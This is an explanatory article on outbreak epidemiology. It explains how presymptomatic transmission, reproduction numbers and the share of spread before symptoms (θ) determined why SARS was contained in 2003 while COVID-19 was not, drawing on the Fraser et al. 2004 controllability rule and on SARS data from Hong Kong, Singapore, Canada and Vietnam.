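# Presymptomatic spread and why SARS was contained but COVID-19 was not

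## How an outbreak grows and what stops it

Presymptomatic transmission is the spread of an infection by people who will develop symptoms but have none yet. The basic method of outbreak control, finding sick people and isolating them, cannot prevent infections that happen before symptoms appear. Epidemiologists use presymptomatic transmission to explain why SARS was contained but COVID-19, which is caused by a related coronavirus, was not.

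Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in southern China in November 2002 and affected 29 countries and areas. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in its *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015). On 5 July 2003, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported that the last known chain of person-to-person spread, in Taiwan, had stopped. COVID-19, by contrast, was still circulating worldwide in late June 2026, and countries had by then reported over 779 million confirmed cases and over seven million deaths, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2026).

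Higher contagiousness doesn't explain why COVID-19 escaped containment when SARS did not. Before any control measures, each SARS case caused about three new infections on average. Early estimates for the original COVID-19 virus in Wuhan ranged from 2 to 4, according to *The changing epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2* (Koelle, Martin and colleagues, 2022). Later variants were more contagious, but they arrived after containment had already failed.

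### Reproduction numbers and generations

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections one case causes when nobody is immune and nobody does anything to stop the spread. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average given the immunity and control measures actually in place. An outbreak grows while R is above one and shrinks while R is below one.

If R0 is 3, one infected person infects three others, those three infect nine, and the numbers continue through 27 and 81 to 243 new cases in the fifth generation, or 364 people in all. If control measures then reduce new infections to 0.6 per case, the next five generations have roughly 146, 87, 52, 31 and 19 new cases. The outbreak shrinks more slowly than it grew, taking eleven generations to fall below one new case. About another 364 people are infected during the decline, so half of all cases come after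 the measures have started to work.

The real numbers for SARS were close to these. In *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Wallinga and Teunis (2004) estimated R for Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada from little more than the dates when patients fell ill. They used the gap between each pair of patients' dates to calculate how likely it was that one had infected the other, then added up these probabilities to estimate how many people each patient had infected. Before WHO's global alert of 12 March 2003, each case caused about three others. Afterwards the figure was about 0.7, though in Canada it was around 1.0. Immunity can't explain the drop, since Hong Kong had only 1,755 cases among nearly seven million people.

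If control measures caused the entire fall in transmission, they prevented about 77% of the infections that would otherwise have happened. That is enough to stop a disease with an R0 of up to about 4.3. Wallinga and Teunis judged this reduction "barely sufficient" for SARS.

R is an average, and individual cases vary widely in how many people they infect. In the first wave of COVID-19, about 10% of cases caused 80% of further infections, according to the studies that Koelle and colleagues review. When a few people cause most infections, chance has a large effect on an outbreak's size. Wallinga and Teunis ran 10,000 simulated outbreaks with identical SARS-like settings and got a mean of 685 cases, with a 95% range of 27 to 2,446. A small outbreak is therefore weak evidence of good control, since some outbreaks die out by chance with no control at all.

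The other quantity that matters is the generation time, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. The moment of infection is rarely observed, so researchers usually measure the time between the two people's first symptoms instead, which averaged 8.4 days for SARS in Singapore. At that pace, the five generations of growth in the example take six weeks. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives the doubling time of a growing outbreak as roughly ln(2) × Tg / (R0 − 1), where Tg is the generation time. Halving the generation time therefore halves the doubling time, even though each person infects no more people than before.

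### Infectious before symptoms, or without them

The incubation period is the time from infection to first symptoms. The latent period is the time from infection to when a person can infect others. If the latent period is shorter, an infected person can spread the disease for days before feeling ill, which is called presymptomatic transmission.

The length of the incubation period alone explains little about why SARS was contained but COVID-19 was not. *Zero-Covid Strategy*, a commentary on China's containment policy, gives median incubation periods of 4.6 days for SARS and 6.4 days for COVID-19. The main difference was that people could pass on COVID-19 while incubating it, whereas investigators of SARS clusters had found no confirmed case of transmission during incubation.

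An asymptomatic infection, unlike a presymptomatic one, never produces symptoms. The two look identical on the day of a test, and only follow-up can distinguish them. In *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022) counted a COVID-19 infection as asymptomatic only if the person stayed free of symptoms until the end of a set period, for instance seven days or more after the first positive test. Surveys that tested people once, without follow-up, often reported that 80% or more of infections were asymptomatic, but many of those people would have fallen ill later that week.

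Someone with a presymptomatic infection can eventually come to a doctor's attention, and health workers can then look for the people they infected, although late. People with asymptomatic infections never develop symptoms, so only a test or a link to another case will reveal them. But people with asymptomatic COVID-19 infected a smaller share of their contacts than people with symptoms did. Both kinds of spread count towards θ (theta), the fraction of all transmission that comes from cases nobody has detected yet, usually people without symptoms at the time. Fraser and colleagues based their 2004 rule for when an outbreak is controllable on θ and R0.

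### Isolation, quarantine and contact tracing

Isolation separates people known to be infected from everyone else, while quarantine separates people who may have been infected but are not known to be. People mix the two up in everyday speech, but the International Health Regulations, the international law on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, reserve quarantine for "suspect persons who are not ill" (text circulated with WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024).

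Isolation can begin only once someone has identified a case. If health workers perfectly isolate people the moment they develop symptoms, the only remaining infections are those each person caused beforehand. In the example above, R falls from an R0 of 3 to 0.6 if the average case causes 0.6 infections before isolation and none after. If the average case causes 1.5 before isolation, the outbreak keeps growing however strict the isolation is.

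Quarantine is the remedy for presymptomatic spread. In WHO's guideline (2024), contact tracing begins after a diagnosis. Tracers find the people the patient may have infected, and those people go into quarantine. If one of them becomes infectious before feeling ill, there should be nobody around to infect.

Contact tracers can also work backwards to find whoever infected the patient. This is worth doing when a few people cause most infections, because the source may well have infected many others. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) recommends backward tracing for finding superspreaders and the places where they infect people.

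All of these measures have to be quick relative to the generation time. If people pass the infection on within a few days of catching it, tracers who need a week will reach contacts who have already infected others. Thompson and colleagues point to phone apps as one way to speed up tracing, though the apps had mixed results during COVID-19.

### The first alarm and case finding

People use "detection" to mean both the first alarm, when anyone first learns that an outbreak exists, and case finding, which means locating each further case after the alarm. A single outbreak may require case finding thousands of times.

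The international alarm over SARS came late. According to a chronology from WHO (2003), the first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002, and the Chinese health ministry's report of an outbreak, which listed 305 cases, reached WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. Health workers could, however, speed up case finding during the outbreak. In Taiwan, public campaigns persuaded people to check themselves often for fever and go promptly to special clinics, which greatly shortened the time between first symptoms and isolation. Delays also shortened in Hong Kong.

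A late alarm means there are more cases when the response begins, whereas slow case finding raises R and so can make the response fail altogether.

Suppose responders learn of one outbreak after two generations, when it has 9 new cases, but find infected people so slowly that R falls only from 3 to 1.2. They learn of another after five generations, when it has 243 new cases, but find infected people quickly enough to bring R down to 0.6. Ten generations later, the first outbreak has about 56 new cases and is still growing, while the second is down to one or two.

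*The potential of targeted antibody prophylaxis in SARS outbreak control* modelled SARS with an R0 of 3 and found that patients had to reach hospital within 4.3 days of their first symptoms for hospital admission to control the outbreak without other measures against spread in the community. That delay was tolerable because SARS patients became most infectious some time after falling ill. For a disease that spreads mainly before symptoms, admitting patients as soon as symptoms began would still be too late to control an outbreak this way. Fraser and colleagues include such delays in θ, since each day between symptoms and isolation adds to the share of spread that happens before anyone intervenes.

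Even so, starting control measures one week later made the average SARS outbreak 2.6 times larger and four weeks longer in simulations by Wallinga and Teunis. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. A week is five sixths of a SARS generation, long enough for an outbreak with an R of 3 to grow about 2.5-fold. Once R falls to 0.7, reversing that growth takes two and a half generations, or about three weeks, so the outbreak lasts about four weeks longer including the initial delay.

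A late alarm can also cause slow case finding. Tracers can interview only so many patients a day, and laboratories can process only so many tests. Once cases exceed that capacity, Thompson and colleagues warn, containment by isolation and tracing may become infeasible. Tracers then miss contacts, more of whom infect others before isolation, and R rises, perhaps back above one. In the worked example, R stays at 0.6 whether responders start with 243 cases or 2,430, but a real health department might be able to hold it there only with the smaller number. The two problems still have different remedies. Better surveillance raises the alarm earlier, while faster testing and more tracers help only once people know what they are looking for.

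### Three meanings of "under control"

Officials who say that an outbreak is under control may mean quite different things, and Thompson and colleagues set out three of them.

The most demanding aim of outbreak control is local elimination, which means using public health measures to bring transmission within a defined area to zero. Responders to Ebola outbreaks in sub-Saharan Africa have aimed for this, as did Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China for part of the COVID-19 pandemic. A weaker aim is to hold R below one, so that cases decline. The British government adopted this aim for mpox in 2022–2023, when elimination seemed impossible in the time available. The weakest aim is to keep harm manageable by holding severe cases below some threshold, such as the number that hospitals can treat, while infections continue. Many governments imposed lockdowns in 2020 for this purpose.

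An R below one leads to elimination if it lasts long enough, so the first two meanings of control are easy to confuse. Lockdowns pushed the R of COVID-19 below one in many places, but cases often rose again after governments lifted them. Thompson and colleagues suggest that, if control means manageable harm, COVID-19 might be called under control today wherever vaccination has made severe illness less likely. Whether COVID-19 escaped control therefore depends on which of the three meanings one uses.

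"Contained" here means that all chains of transmission ended, not just that the disease spread more slowly or caused fewer deaths. SARS was contained everywhere it had spread. New Zealand ended its early chains of COVID-19, but a country that does so alone stays free of the virus only until a traveller brings it back.

Showing that an outbreak has ended takes time because nobody can observe the absence of a virus directly. Health workers in Taiwan isolated the last probable SARS case on 15 June 2003, and WHO waited for two 10-day incubation periods to pass without another before declaring the chain of transmission broken. Anyone whom that patient had infected should have fallen ill by then. But this test depends on infected people falling ill, because the virus could spread among people without symptoms for those 20 days without producing a case that a doctor would recognise.

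## How SARS spread for months and was still stopped, 2002 to 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in southern China's Guangdong province, but investigators identified the case as SARS only in retrospect. The virus most likely came from small wild mammals sold in the region's crowded markets, according to the US Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). By mid-December it had reached two more cities in the province.

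Chinese health officials knew of the outbreak before WHO did. In January a team from the provincial government and the national health ministry investigated a cluster of cases in Zhongshan. On 21 January it concluded that the patients had an atypical pneumonia, probably viral. This first warning came within 66 days of the Foshan case and three weeks before China's report to WHO. The team recommended a system for reporting cases, and every hospital in Guangdong received its findings.

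The warning had little effect. It arrived around Chinese New Year, when many health officials were on leave and much of the population was travelling. Starting on 31 January, a patient in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, passed through three hospitals and infected an estimated 200 people, many of them hospital workers. In February a senior scientist at the Chinese Center for Disease Control announced that he suspected the cause was *Chlamydia*, a familiar kind of bacterium that doctors had no special reason to fear.

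WHO first heard of the outbreak through emails, internet chat rooms and local news stories that electronic monitoring services had picked up. It questioned the Chinese government on 10 February and learned the next day of 305 cases and five deaths. On 21 February, a doctor from Guangdong who was already ill was staying at the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. Twelve other people at the hotel caught the virus, and between them they carried it to Singapore, Vietnam, Canada, Ireland and the United States. WHO estimated that most of the world's roughly 8,000 probable cases traced back to this one patient.

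On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO infectious disease specialist in Vietnam who later died of SARS, reported a worrying case of pneumonia at a hospital in Hanoi. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. A second alert on 15 March named the disease, listed its symptoms and asked travellers who developed them after visiting an affected area to report to a health worker.

By 12 March the virus had been spreading among people for at least 116 days. WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July, 115 days later. A case appeared in Singapore that September, in a researcher who had apparently caught the virus from contaminated laboratory samples.

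### Slow growth and superspreading

An outbreak with an R of 3 and 8.4 days between generations would grow from one case to tens of thousands in 87 days. China reported 305 cases in that time, so either officials missed nearly all cases or SARS spread more slowly at first than it did later.

The growth rate gives a way to check. Lipsitch, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Transmission Dynamics and Control of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, estimated R with the formula

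R = 1 + λv + f(1 − f)(λv)²

Here λ is the daily growth rate, the natural logarithm of the total number of cases, divided by the number of days since the first case. v is the interval between the first symptoms of successive cases, and f is the fraction of that interval before a person becomes infectious. Hong Kong had 425 cases 41 days after its first, which gives an R between 2.2 and 3.6 for intervals of 8 to 12 days.

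China's 305 cases in 87 days give an R of only about 1.6, using the 8.4-day serial interval from Singapore. Even if officials had missed nine in ten cases, R would have been about 1.9. These estimates are rough because animals may have infected several of the early patients separately, and the Foshan patient may not have been the first. But they suggest that the late alarm would have done more damage if SARS had spread as fast in Guangdong as it later did in Hong Kong.

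Superspreading, in which one person infects many others, may explain the slow start. In Singapore, five people infected 103 of the first 201 probable cases. *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Chen, Chow and colleagues, 2006) found that 76 of 98 patients at one Singapore hospital had infected nobody. When most patients infect nobody, many chains of infection die out by themselves, and the outbreak takes off only once somebody infects dozens of people.

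Lipsitch and colleagues calculated how superspreading affects the chance that an imported case starts an outbreak. If R is 2 and the number of people each case infects varies only by chance, a single imported case starts an outbreak about 80% of the time. In their most uneven scenario, where the variance in that number is 20 times its mean, the probability falls to about 11%. Even then, 20 separate imported cases would start an outbreak about 90% of the time. Superspreading could therefore have delayed the epidemic in Guangdong, but not for long.

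Some superspreading depended more on the place than on the patient. More than 300 people fell ill at Amoy Gardens, a group of apartment towers in Hong Kong, in late March. Investigators think the virus travelled through the buildings' sewage pipes and into the air, whereas SARS usually spread in droplets between people at close range. Researchers found few risk factors for superspreading among patients, but these included more severe illness, slightly older age and more contacts.

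### R fell before there was a test

The fall in R that Wallinga and Teunis found differed among the four places, though infections from the same patient had reached them at nearly the same time. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Place | R before the alert of 12 March | R after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 3.6 (3.1–4.2) | 0.7 (0.7–0.8) |
| Vietnam | 2.4 (1.8–3.1) | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
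| Singapore | 3.1 (2.3–4.0) | 0.7 (0.6–0.9) |
| Canada | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) | 1.0 (0.9–1.2) |

Singapore's contact tracers had recorded who infected whom, which allowed a more direct count. People who fell ill in the first week of the outbreak infected seven others on average. Those who fell ill in the second week infected 1.6, and in most later weeks the average was below one. The figure of seven is based on very few patients, so it is weak evidence about R0, but the other estimates also show a decline.

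Most of this fall happened in mid-March, before scientists identified the coronavirus responsible on 16 April, so health workers brought SARS under control with no diagnostic test, vaccine or proven treatment. After months of unheeded warnings, case finding began to work within weeks because it required little more than taking temperatures and asking patients where they had been.

Asking about exposure mattered as much as taking temperatures, because SARS was hard to recognise from symptoms alone. Fewer than a third of patients had respiratory symptoms at first, and changes on a chest X-ray could take seven to ten days to appear, according to *Wresting SARS from Uncertainty* (Lingappa, McDonald and colleagues, 2004). Even the laboratory tests developed later found the virus in the airways of fewer than half of patients during the first four days of illness. But most patients had clearly been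 near another SARS patient or in an affected area, so a fever and a history of exposure were usually enough to justify isolation.

Isolation's share of the fall in R is harder to establish. Hong Kong's authorities urged people to go to hospital as soon as they felt ill, and traced and quarantined the contacts of confirmed and suspected cases. Residents also avoided restaurants and other public places. By late March, the average delay between first symptoms and admission had fallen by only about a day, which probably reduced transmission by about a tenth. Less mixing and better hospital infection control probably account for most of the rest of the fall.

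### Why hospitals had time to act

SARS patients became most infectious unusually late in their illness, whereas patients with influenza and most other respiratory infections that people worry about are infectious early.

Peiris, Chu and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical progression and viral load in a community outbreak*, followed 75 patients from Amoy Gardens for three weeks. They measured the amount of virus (the viral load) in fluid from the back of the nose in 14 of these patients. It peaked on day 10 of illness and by day 15 had fallen below its level at admission. Lingappa and colleagues, drawing on several studies, put the peak at day 11 or 12.

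A typical patient was admitted to hospital five to seven days before the viral load peaked. In *Epidemiological determinants of spread of causal agent of severe acute respiratory syndrome*, Donnelly, Ghani and colleagues (2003) analysed 1,425 Hong Kong cases. The average time from first symptoms to admission was between three and five days, and it was longer early in the epidemic. The mean incubation period was 6.4 days, which need not conflict with the median of 4.6 days given earlier, because a few long incubations can raise the mean.

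Suppose, for example, that each patient would infect three people over ten days of illness without isolation, and that isolation after five days prevents all further infections. If infectiousness rises steadily from zero over the ten days, only a quarter of the infections happen before isolation, so R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. If patients are equally infectious on all ten days, half of the infections happen before isolation, so R is 1.5 and the outbreak grows.

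Viral load is only a proxy for infectiousness, since a patient with a lot of virus in the nose may be alone in a side room. But the Singapore tracing data suggested the same pattern, as longer delays before isolation appeared to lead to disproportionately more infections.

SARS patients went to hospital because they were severely ill. Donnelly and colleagues estimated that the disease killed 13% of patients under 60 and 43% of those aged 60 or over, though a second statistical method gave 7% and 55%. Among the Amoy Gardens patients, one in five developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Patients often got worse again after seeming to recover, and fever returned in 85% of them after about nine days, close to the peak in viral load. Few people could have stayed at home through such an illness, and a usually mild disease would have left many more cases for contact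 tracers to find.

Hospital admission did not have to catch everyone in time, because quarantine could make up part of the difference. Lipsitch and colleagues expressed R under both measures as

R × (1 − q) × (D′ / D)

where q is the share of infected contacts who enter quarantine before they become infectious, and D′/D is the fraction of the infectious period that remains once patients go into isolation. Starting from an R of 3, halving the infectious period and quarantining a third of infected contacts brings R down to exactly one. Anything beyond that makes the outbreak shrink. The formula assumes that quarantined people infect nobody and that patients are equally infectious throughout their illness. The second assumption probably makes it too pessimistic about early isolation of SARS patients.

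In the same model, quarantining a larger share of each patient's contacts beyond a certain point reduces the total number of days people spend in quarantine, because the outbreak ends sooner.

### Hospitals spread SARS before they contained it

A serious drawback of late infectiousness was that patients were becoming more infectious just as they arrived on wards where, early in the outbreak, nobody suspected SARS. At Hong Kong's Prince of Wales Hospital, one patient admitted in early March infected at least 125 people. Health workers made up 22% of all probable cases in the city, according to the review *Epidemiology of the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*.

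Toronto's outbreak began with a woman who returned from Hong Kong on 23 February and died at home on 5 March. Her son, who had cared for her, entered hospital on 7 March. He infected many patients and staff before he died on 13 March, one day after WHO's global alert. Patients who had shared rooms with him infected scores of others, and the same thing happened in several other hospitals in the area.

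Ontario declared an emergency on 26 March. It stopped patient transfers between hospitals, limited visitors, created separate SARS units and had staff screen everyone entering hospitals for symptoms. These measures worked because SARS in Toronto had hardly spread outside hospitals. After officials relaxed the measures, a second wave began in mid-May, and hospitals again brought it under control quickly. The second wave may partly explain why Canada's average R after the alert was as high as 1.0.

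In Singapore, SARS spread through three major hospitals in succession. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) describes a different response at each. The authorities closed one hospital entirely and, at another, moved everyone who might be infected to a dedicated SARS hospital. Gopalakrishna and colleagues judged that finding cases early and following up every exposed patient, worker and visitor mattered most. Visitor records were valuable because they identified people who could have carried the infection home. Singapore also quarantined all contacts of known patients for ten days and checked travellers for fever at its airports and seaports.

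Taiwan had few cases until mid-April, when a lapse in infection control at one hospital started a much larger outbreak. The response included the fever campaign and special clinics described earlier. According to Lingappa and colleagues, the disease stayed mostly inside hospitals in Singapore, Canada and Vietnam and ended there, but it spread widely in the community in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where hospitals did not control it quickly enough.

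Vietnam eliminated SARS by the end of April, before Canada or Singapore, even though it had fewer medical resources than either. Urbani's early report and a forceful government response deserve much of the credit. Participants at the Institute of Medicine workshop suggested that a lack of equipment may have helped too, because putting a breathing tube into a patient's airway can spread the virus to staff. Large hospitals can also spread it, because many people wait there near undiagnosed patients. Vietnam's outbreak was small, so chance may also have played a part.

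### The evidence that SARS did not spread before symptoms

Epidemiologists concluded early that people with SARS did not infect others before falling ill, mostly because nobody had found an example. By May 2003, Lipsitch and colleagues knew of many cases of transmission immediately after symptoms began, but none before. In Hong Kong, extensive contact tracing had found a contact with symptomatic SARS for all but 8.6% of cases.

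Presymptomatic spread could have exceeded that 8.6%. A sick relative was an obvious explanation for a new case, but because people who live together meet every day, tracers usually could not tell whether the infection had happened the day before the relative's fever started or the day after. The figure also does not show that any presymptomatic spread took place, since patients forget contacts and tracers miss them. In Beijing, further investigation linked many patients with no known source to fever clinics and other places where they had been near SARS patients.

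The viral-load measurements cannot settle the matter directly either. Shedding Hub's *Clinical progression and viral load in a community outbreak*, a data page on the 14 patients, lists samples only from days 5, 10 and 15 of illness. Nobody had measured how much virus these patients carried before they felt ill. It is still reasonable to infer that they carried little, because tests often failed to detect the virus in the first four days of symptoms. The later comparison with COVID-19, in which viral load peaks much earlier, supports this.

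Researchers also worried about silent infections. The Hong Kong review found few infections without symptoms, if any, but in the spring of 2003 researchers did not yet have the large antibody surveys that could have detected them. In one published case, a person with nothing worse than a mild fever passed SARS on, and doctors recognised the infection as SARS only afterwards. Lipsitch and colleagues showed that their estimate of R would hold even if a constant share of infections were silent, since the growth rate would be the same. But they warned that control measures would be less effective if people without symptoms did much of the spreading.

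The best evidence that SARS rarely spread before symptoms may be that the control measures worked. If people had caught it mostly from others who felt well, isolating the sick could not have done much to push R below one. *An Epidemic Model with Infection Age and Vaccination Age Structure*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the timing of infectiousness as one reason SARS was contained. The inference is not conclusive, because quarantine and reduced mixing were happening at the same time and also prevent presymptomatic infections. It does make a large amount of hidden spread unlikely, and Fraser and colleagues later produced a low estimate of θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms.

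### Skill and luck

Most contemporaries were proud of the response. The Institute of Medicine wrote that it "brilliantly outshone past responses to international outbreaks of infectious disease", and particularly credited WHO's network of partner institutions. Lingappa and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called containment within four months of the alert "a remarkable achievement". Both verdicts are fair for the period after March 2003, but not for the winter before, when a provincial warning reached every hospital in Guangdong and changed very little.

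Others put more weight on the virus itself. In 2004 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues concluded that the world had been lucky. Wallinga and Teunis cautioned that equally effective measures might not stop the next new disease and urged researchers to estimate its R0 as early as possible.

The timing of infectiousness was lucky too, not just R0. If patients in the ten-day example above were instead most infectious on the first day of illness and became steadily less so, perfect isolation on day five would prevent only a quarter of infections, and R would fall from 3 to 2.25.

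## The 2004 rule linking containment to spread before symptoms

In April 2004, nine months after the SARS outbreak ended, Christophe Fraser, Steven Riley, Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson turned the point about timing into a general rule. They had worked on the Hong Kong data and wanted to know whether the methods that stopped SARS would stop the next new disease. They considered only isolating people with symptoms and tracing and quarantining their contacts, which can both be done without a vaccine or treatment. They found that the success of these measures depends as much on θ, the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms, as on R0.

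### Infectiousness and symptoms over time

The model describes a typical infected person with two curves. Both are functions of τ (tau), the time since that person's infection.

β(τ) is infectiousness, the rate at which the person infects others at time τ if nobody is immune. S(τ) is the probability that the person still has no symptoms at time τ. It starts at one and falls as people become ill. If some infections never cause symptoms, S(τ) levels off at the proportion of such infections instead of falling to zero.

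R0 is the number of people a case infects over the whole course of the infection, so it is the area under the infectiousness curve:

R0 = ∫ β(τ) dτ

Multiplying β(τ) by S(τ) leaves only the infections that come from people without symptoms. θ is their share of the total:

θ = ∫ β(τ)S(τ) dτ / ∫ β(τ) dτ

For example, suppose a person with a made-up disease infects nobody for the first two days, then an average of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 people on days three to six, for an R0 of 3. All infected people are still free of symptoms on day three, half on day four, a fifth on day five and none on day six. The average person therefore infects 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 others before symptoms start, and θ is 1.2 / 3, or 0.4.

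A long incubation period doesn't by itself make θ high. Smallpox takes an average of 12.5 days to cause a fever (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008, *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*), but patients infect almost nobody in that time. Influenza takes only about two days to cause symptoms, but a large part of its spread may happen before they appear.

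### The limit on isolation

Suppose that health workers isolate people the moment symptoms appear, with efficacy ε (epsilon). This can mean either the fraction of people they isolate or how far isolation reduces each person's infectiousness. At time τ, a fraction S(τ) of infected people have no symptoms and spread the disease at the full rate. The rest have symptoms, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the infections they would have caused. The infectiousness that remains is β(τ)[1 − ε + εS(τ)], and the area under this new curve is

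R = R0(1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and R is R0 × θ, the number of people an average case infects before symptoms. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below one, which means that θ must be below 1/R0. For the made-up disease, R0 × θ is 1.2, so isolation alone could never contain it, however strict.

Perfect isolation reduces R to R0 times θ, so a very contagious disease can be easier to contain than a less contagious one. With an R0 of 10 and a θ of 0.05, isolation brings R down to 0.5, but with an R0 of 2 and a θ of 0.6, it brings R down only to 1.2.

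For SARS, Fraser and colleagues put θ at no more than 0.11. With θ at that limit and an R0 of 3, R would be 0.33 under perfect isolation, 0.60 if isolation is 90% effective, and almost 1 if it is 75% effective. The earlier example outbreak with 243 new cases would fall below one new case after five generations at an R of 0.33, compared with eleven at 0.60.

When isolation is 75% effective, most of the remaining spread comes from failures of isolation rather than from people without symptoms. Even if SARS had never spread before symptoms, containing it would have required isolation to be at least 67% effective. A θ of 0.11 raises that requirement to 75%, and a θ of 0.3 would have raised it to 95%. The low θ of SARS therefore gave hospitals room for error, though they still had to isolate most patients well.

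### Why delays raise θ

Fraser and colleagues account for the delay between symptoms and isolation by replacing S(τ) in θ with the probability that a person is not yet in isolation at time τ. This can only increase θ.

With Fraser and colleagues' curves for SARS, a fixed two-day delay in isolating patients would raise θ from 0.11 to roughly 0.18, and a four-day delay to roughly 0.3. If R0 is 3, the limit for θ is 0.33, so a four-day delay would leave R at about 0.9 with perfect isolation and about 1.1 with isolation that is 90% effective. Patients in Hong Kong took an average of three to five days to reach hospital, so isolation alone might barely have contained SARS there. This fits the evidence that less mixing and better infection control in hospitals caused most of the fall in R. The margin was probably somewhat wider, since 0.11 was an upper limit for θ.

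The same delay does more harm when a disease runs its course faster. People with influenza are infectious for only three or four days, so someone who feels ill at work in the morning and stays until evening has spent a substantial part of that period among colleagues.

θ also depends on which symptom prompts isolation. Smallpox begins with a fever, and the rash appears about three days later. Nishiura and colleagues used historical records of who had infected whom to work out when transmission happened. They started from the time between one patient's fever and the next patient's, and allowed for the incubation period. Only 2.7% of transmission came before the fever, but another 21.1% came between the fever and the rash. In their example, where each case would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation just before the rash leaves R at 1.43. Isolation at the first sign of fever would bring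 it down to 0.16. Fraser and colleagues thought that most people in a smallpox outbreak would isolate themselves at around the time they became infectious, because the fever would already have made them ill.

The limit applies to any method of finding cases. Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, showed that to control an outbreak, the share of transmission before isolation must be below 1/R0, whether people are isolated after a diagnosis or through contact tracing. This general rule is true almost by definition, because R is R0 multiplied by the share of transmission that isn't prevented, so R is below one exactly when that share is below 1/R0. Estimating the share for a particular disease and health service is the hard part.

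### How contact tracing moves the limit

When someone develops symptoms, contact tracers look for the people they may have infected. Anyone that person infected caught the disease later, so is usually at an earlier stage of infection at that point.

In the made-up disease, someone might infect a colleague on day four and fall ill on day five. If tracers act immediately, the colleague enters quarantine one day after infection, two days before becoming infectious. But if the source infects the colleague on day three and falls ill on day six, the colleague is starting to infect others when the tracers arrive.

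To model this, Fraser and colleagues kept track of how long ago each person was infected and how long the source had been infected at the time. The resulting equations are difficult to solve in general, but they become simple in one special case. Suppose that people without symptoms are equally likely to develop them on any given day, and that infectiousness declines exponentially from the moment of infection. With perfect isolation and perfect tracing, people go on infecting others only while neither they nor their source has symptoms. β(τ) therefore has to be multiplied by S(τ) twice, once for each of them, and the result is

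R = R0 × θ / (2 − θ)

The assumption about infectiousness is unrealistic, as Fraser and colleagues acknowledge, since people are rarely most infectious at the moment of infection. But the formula shows why tracing helps most at intermediate values of θ. With an R0 of 3, it gives these results:

| θ | R with perfect isolation | R with perfect isolation and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
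| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.45 |

Tracing reduces R most when θ is about 0.6, and in the middle of the range it can turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one. It adds little when θ is low, because isolation has already prevented most infections, or when θ is high, because most people have finished infecting others long before their source's symptoms could alert anyone.

Fraser and colleagues also simulated outbreaks with more realistic curves. They found that when isolation was more than 90% effective, tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further fourfold. Tracing can also make up for slow isolation, because contacts may enter quarantine before they have symptoms. A delay between isolating a patient and quarantining their contacts reduces this benefit, and if the delay is long enough, tracing adds almost nothing.

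The model by Fraser and colleagues covers a modest form of contact tracing, in which tracers wait for quarantined people to develop symptoms before looking for those people's contacts. An earlier model by Müller, Kretzschmar and Dietz assumed that tracers could immediately find infected contacts, then those people's infected contacts, and so on down the chain. Fraser's group considered this assumption less realistic when no test exists or when people are infectious only briefly.

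For this reason, two outbreaks in 2026 required different kinds of contact tracing. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* compares Andes virus, which can spread before symptoms, with Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola that apparently does not. Responders to an Andes virus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius had to watch and test contacts who felt well. They diagnosed and isolated the 13 cases quickly, but this approach requires laboratory results within 24 to 48 hours, which are hard to get in rural areas. For Bundibugyo virus, tracers can focus on people with symptoms and on health workers who have touched patients' body fluids.

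### SARS, smallpox, influenza and HIV

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four viruses from published studies. The table's last column follows from their ranges for θ, because perfect isolation can contain a disease with an R0 of up to 1/θ.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | below 11% | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | at least 5 |
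| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | 1–1.25 |

The R0 for SARS came from a model fitted to the course of the Hong Kong outbreak. Lipsitch and colleagues had estimated a wider range, just over 1 to 7, from how fast several SARS outbreaks grew.

Nobody had measured θ for SARS directly, so Fraser and colleagues calculated it from the two curves. They took the timing of symptoms from the Hong Kong patient records analysed in *Epidemiological determinants of spread of causal agent of severe acute respiratory syndrome*, with an updated mean incubation period of 4.25 days. For infectiousness they used the viral load measurements, which they read as peaking between five and ten days after symptoms began. They chose the earliest peak, 9.25 days after infection, to get the highest plausible θ. They gave no minimum because investigators had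 found no case of presymptomatic transmission.

Much of that 11% comes from a minority of patients with long incubation periods. On these figures, roughly one patient in twelve would go more than ten days without symptoms, and in the model these patients become infectious on the same schedule as everyone else. If infectiousness instead depends on when a patient falls ill, the true θ was lower still.

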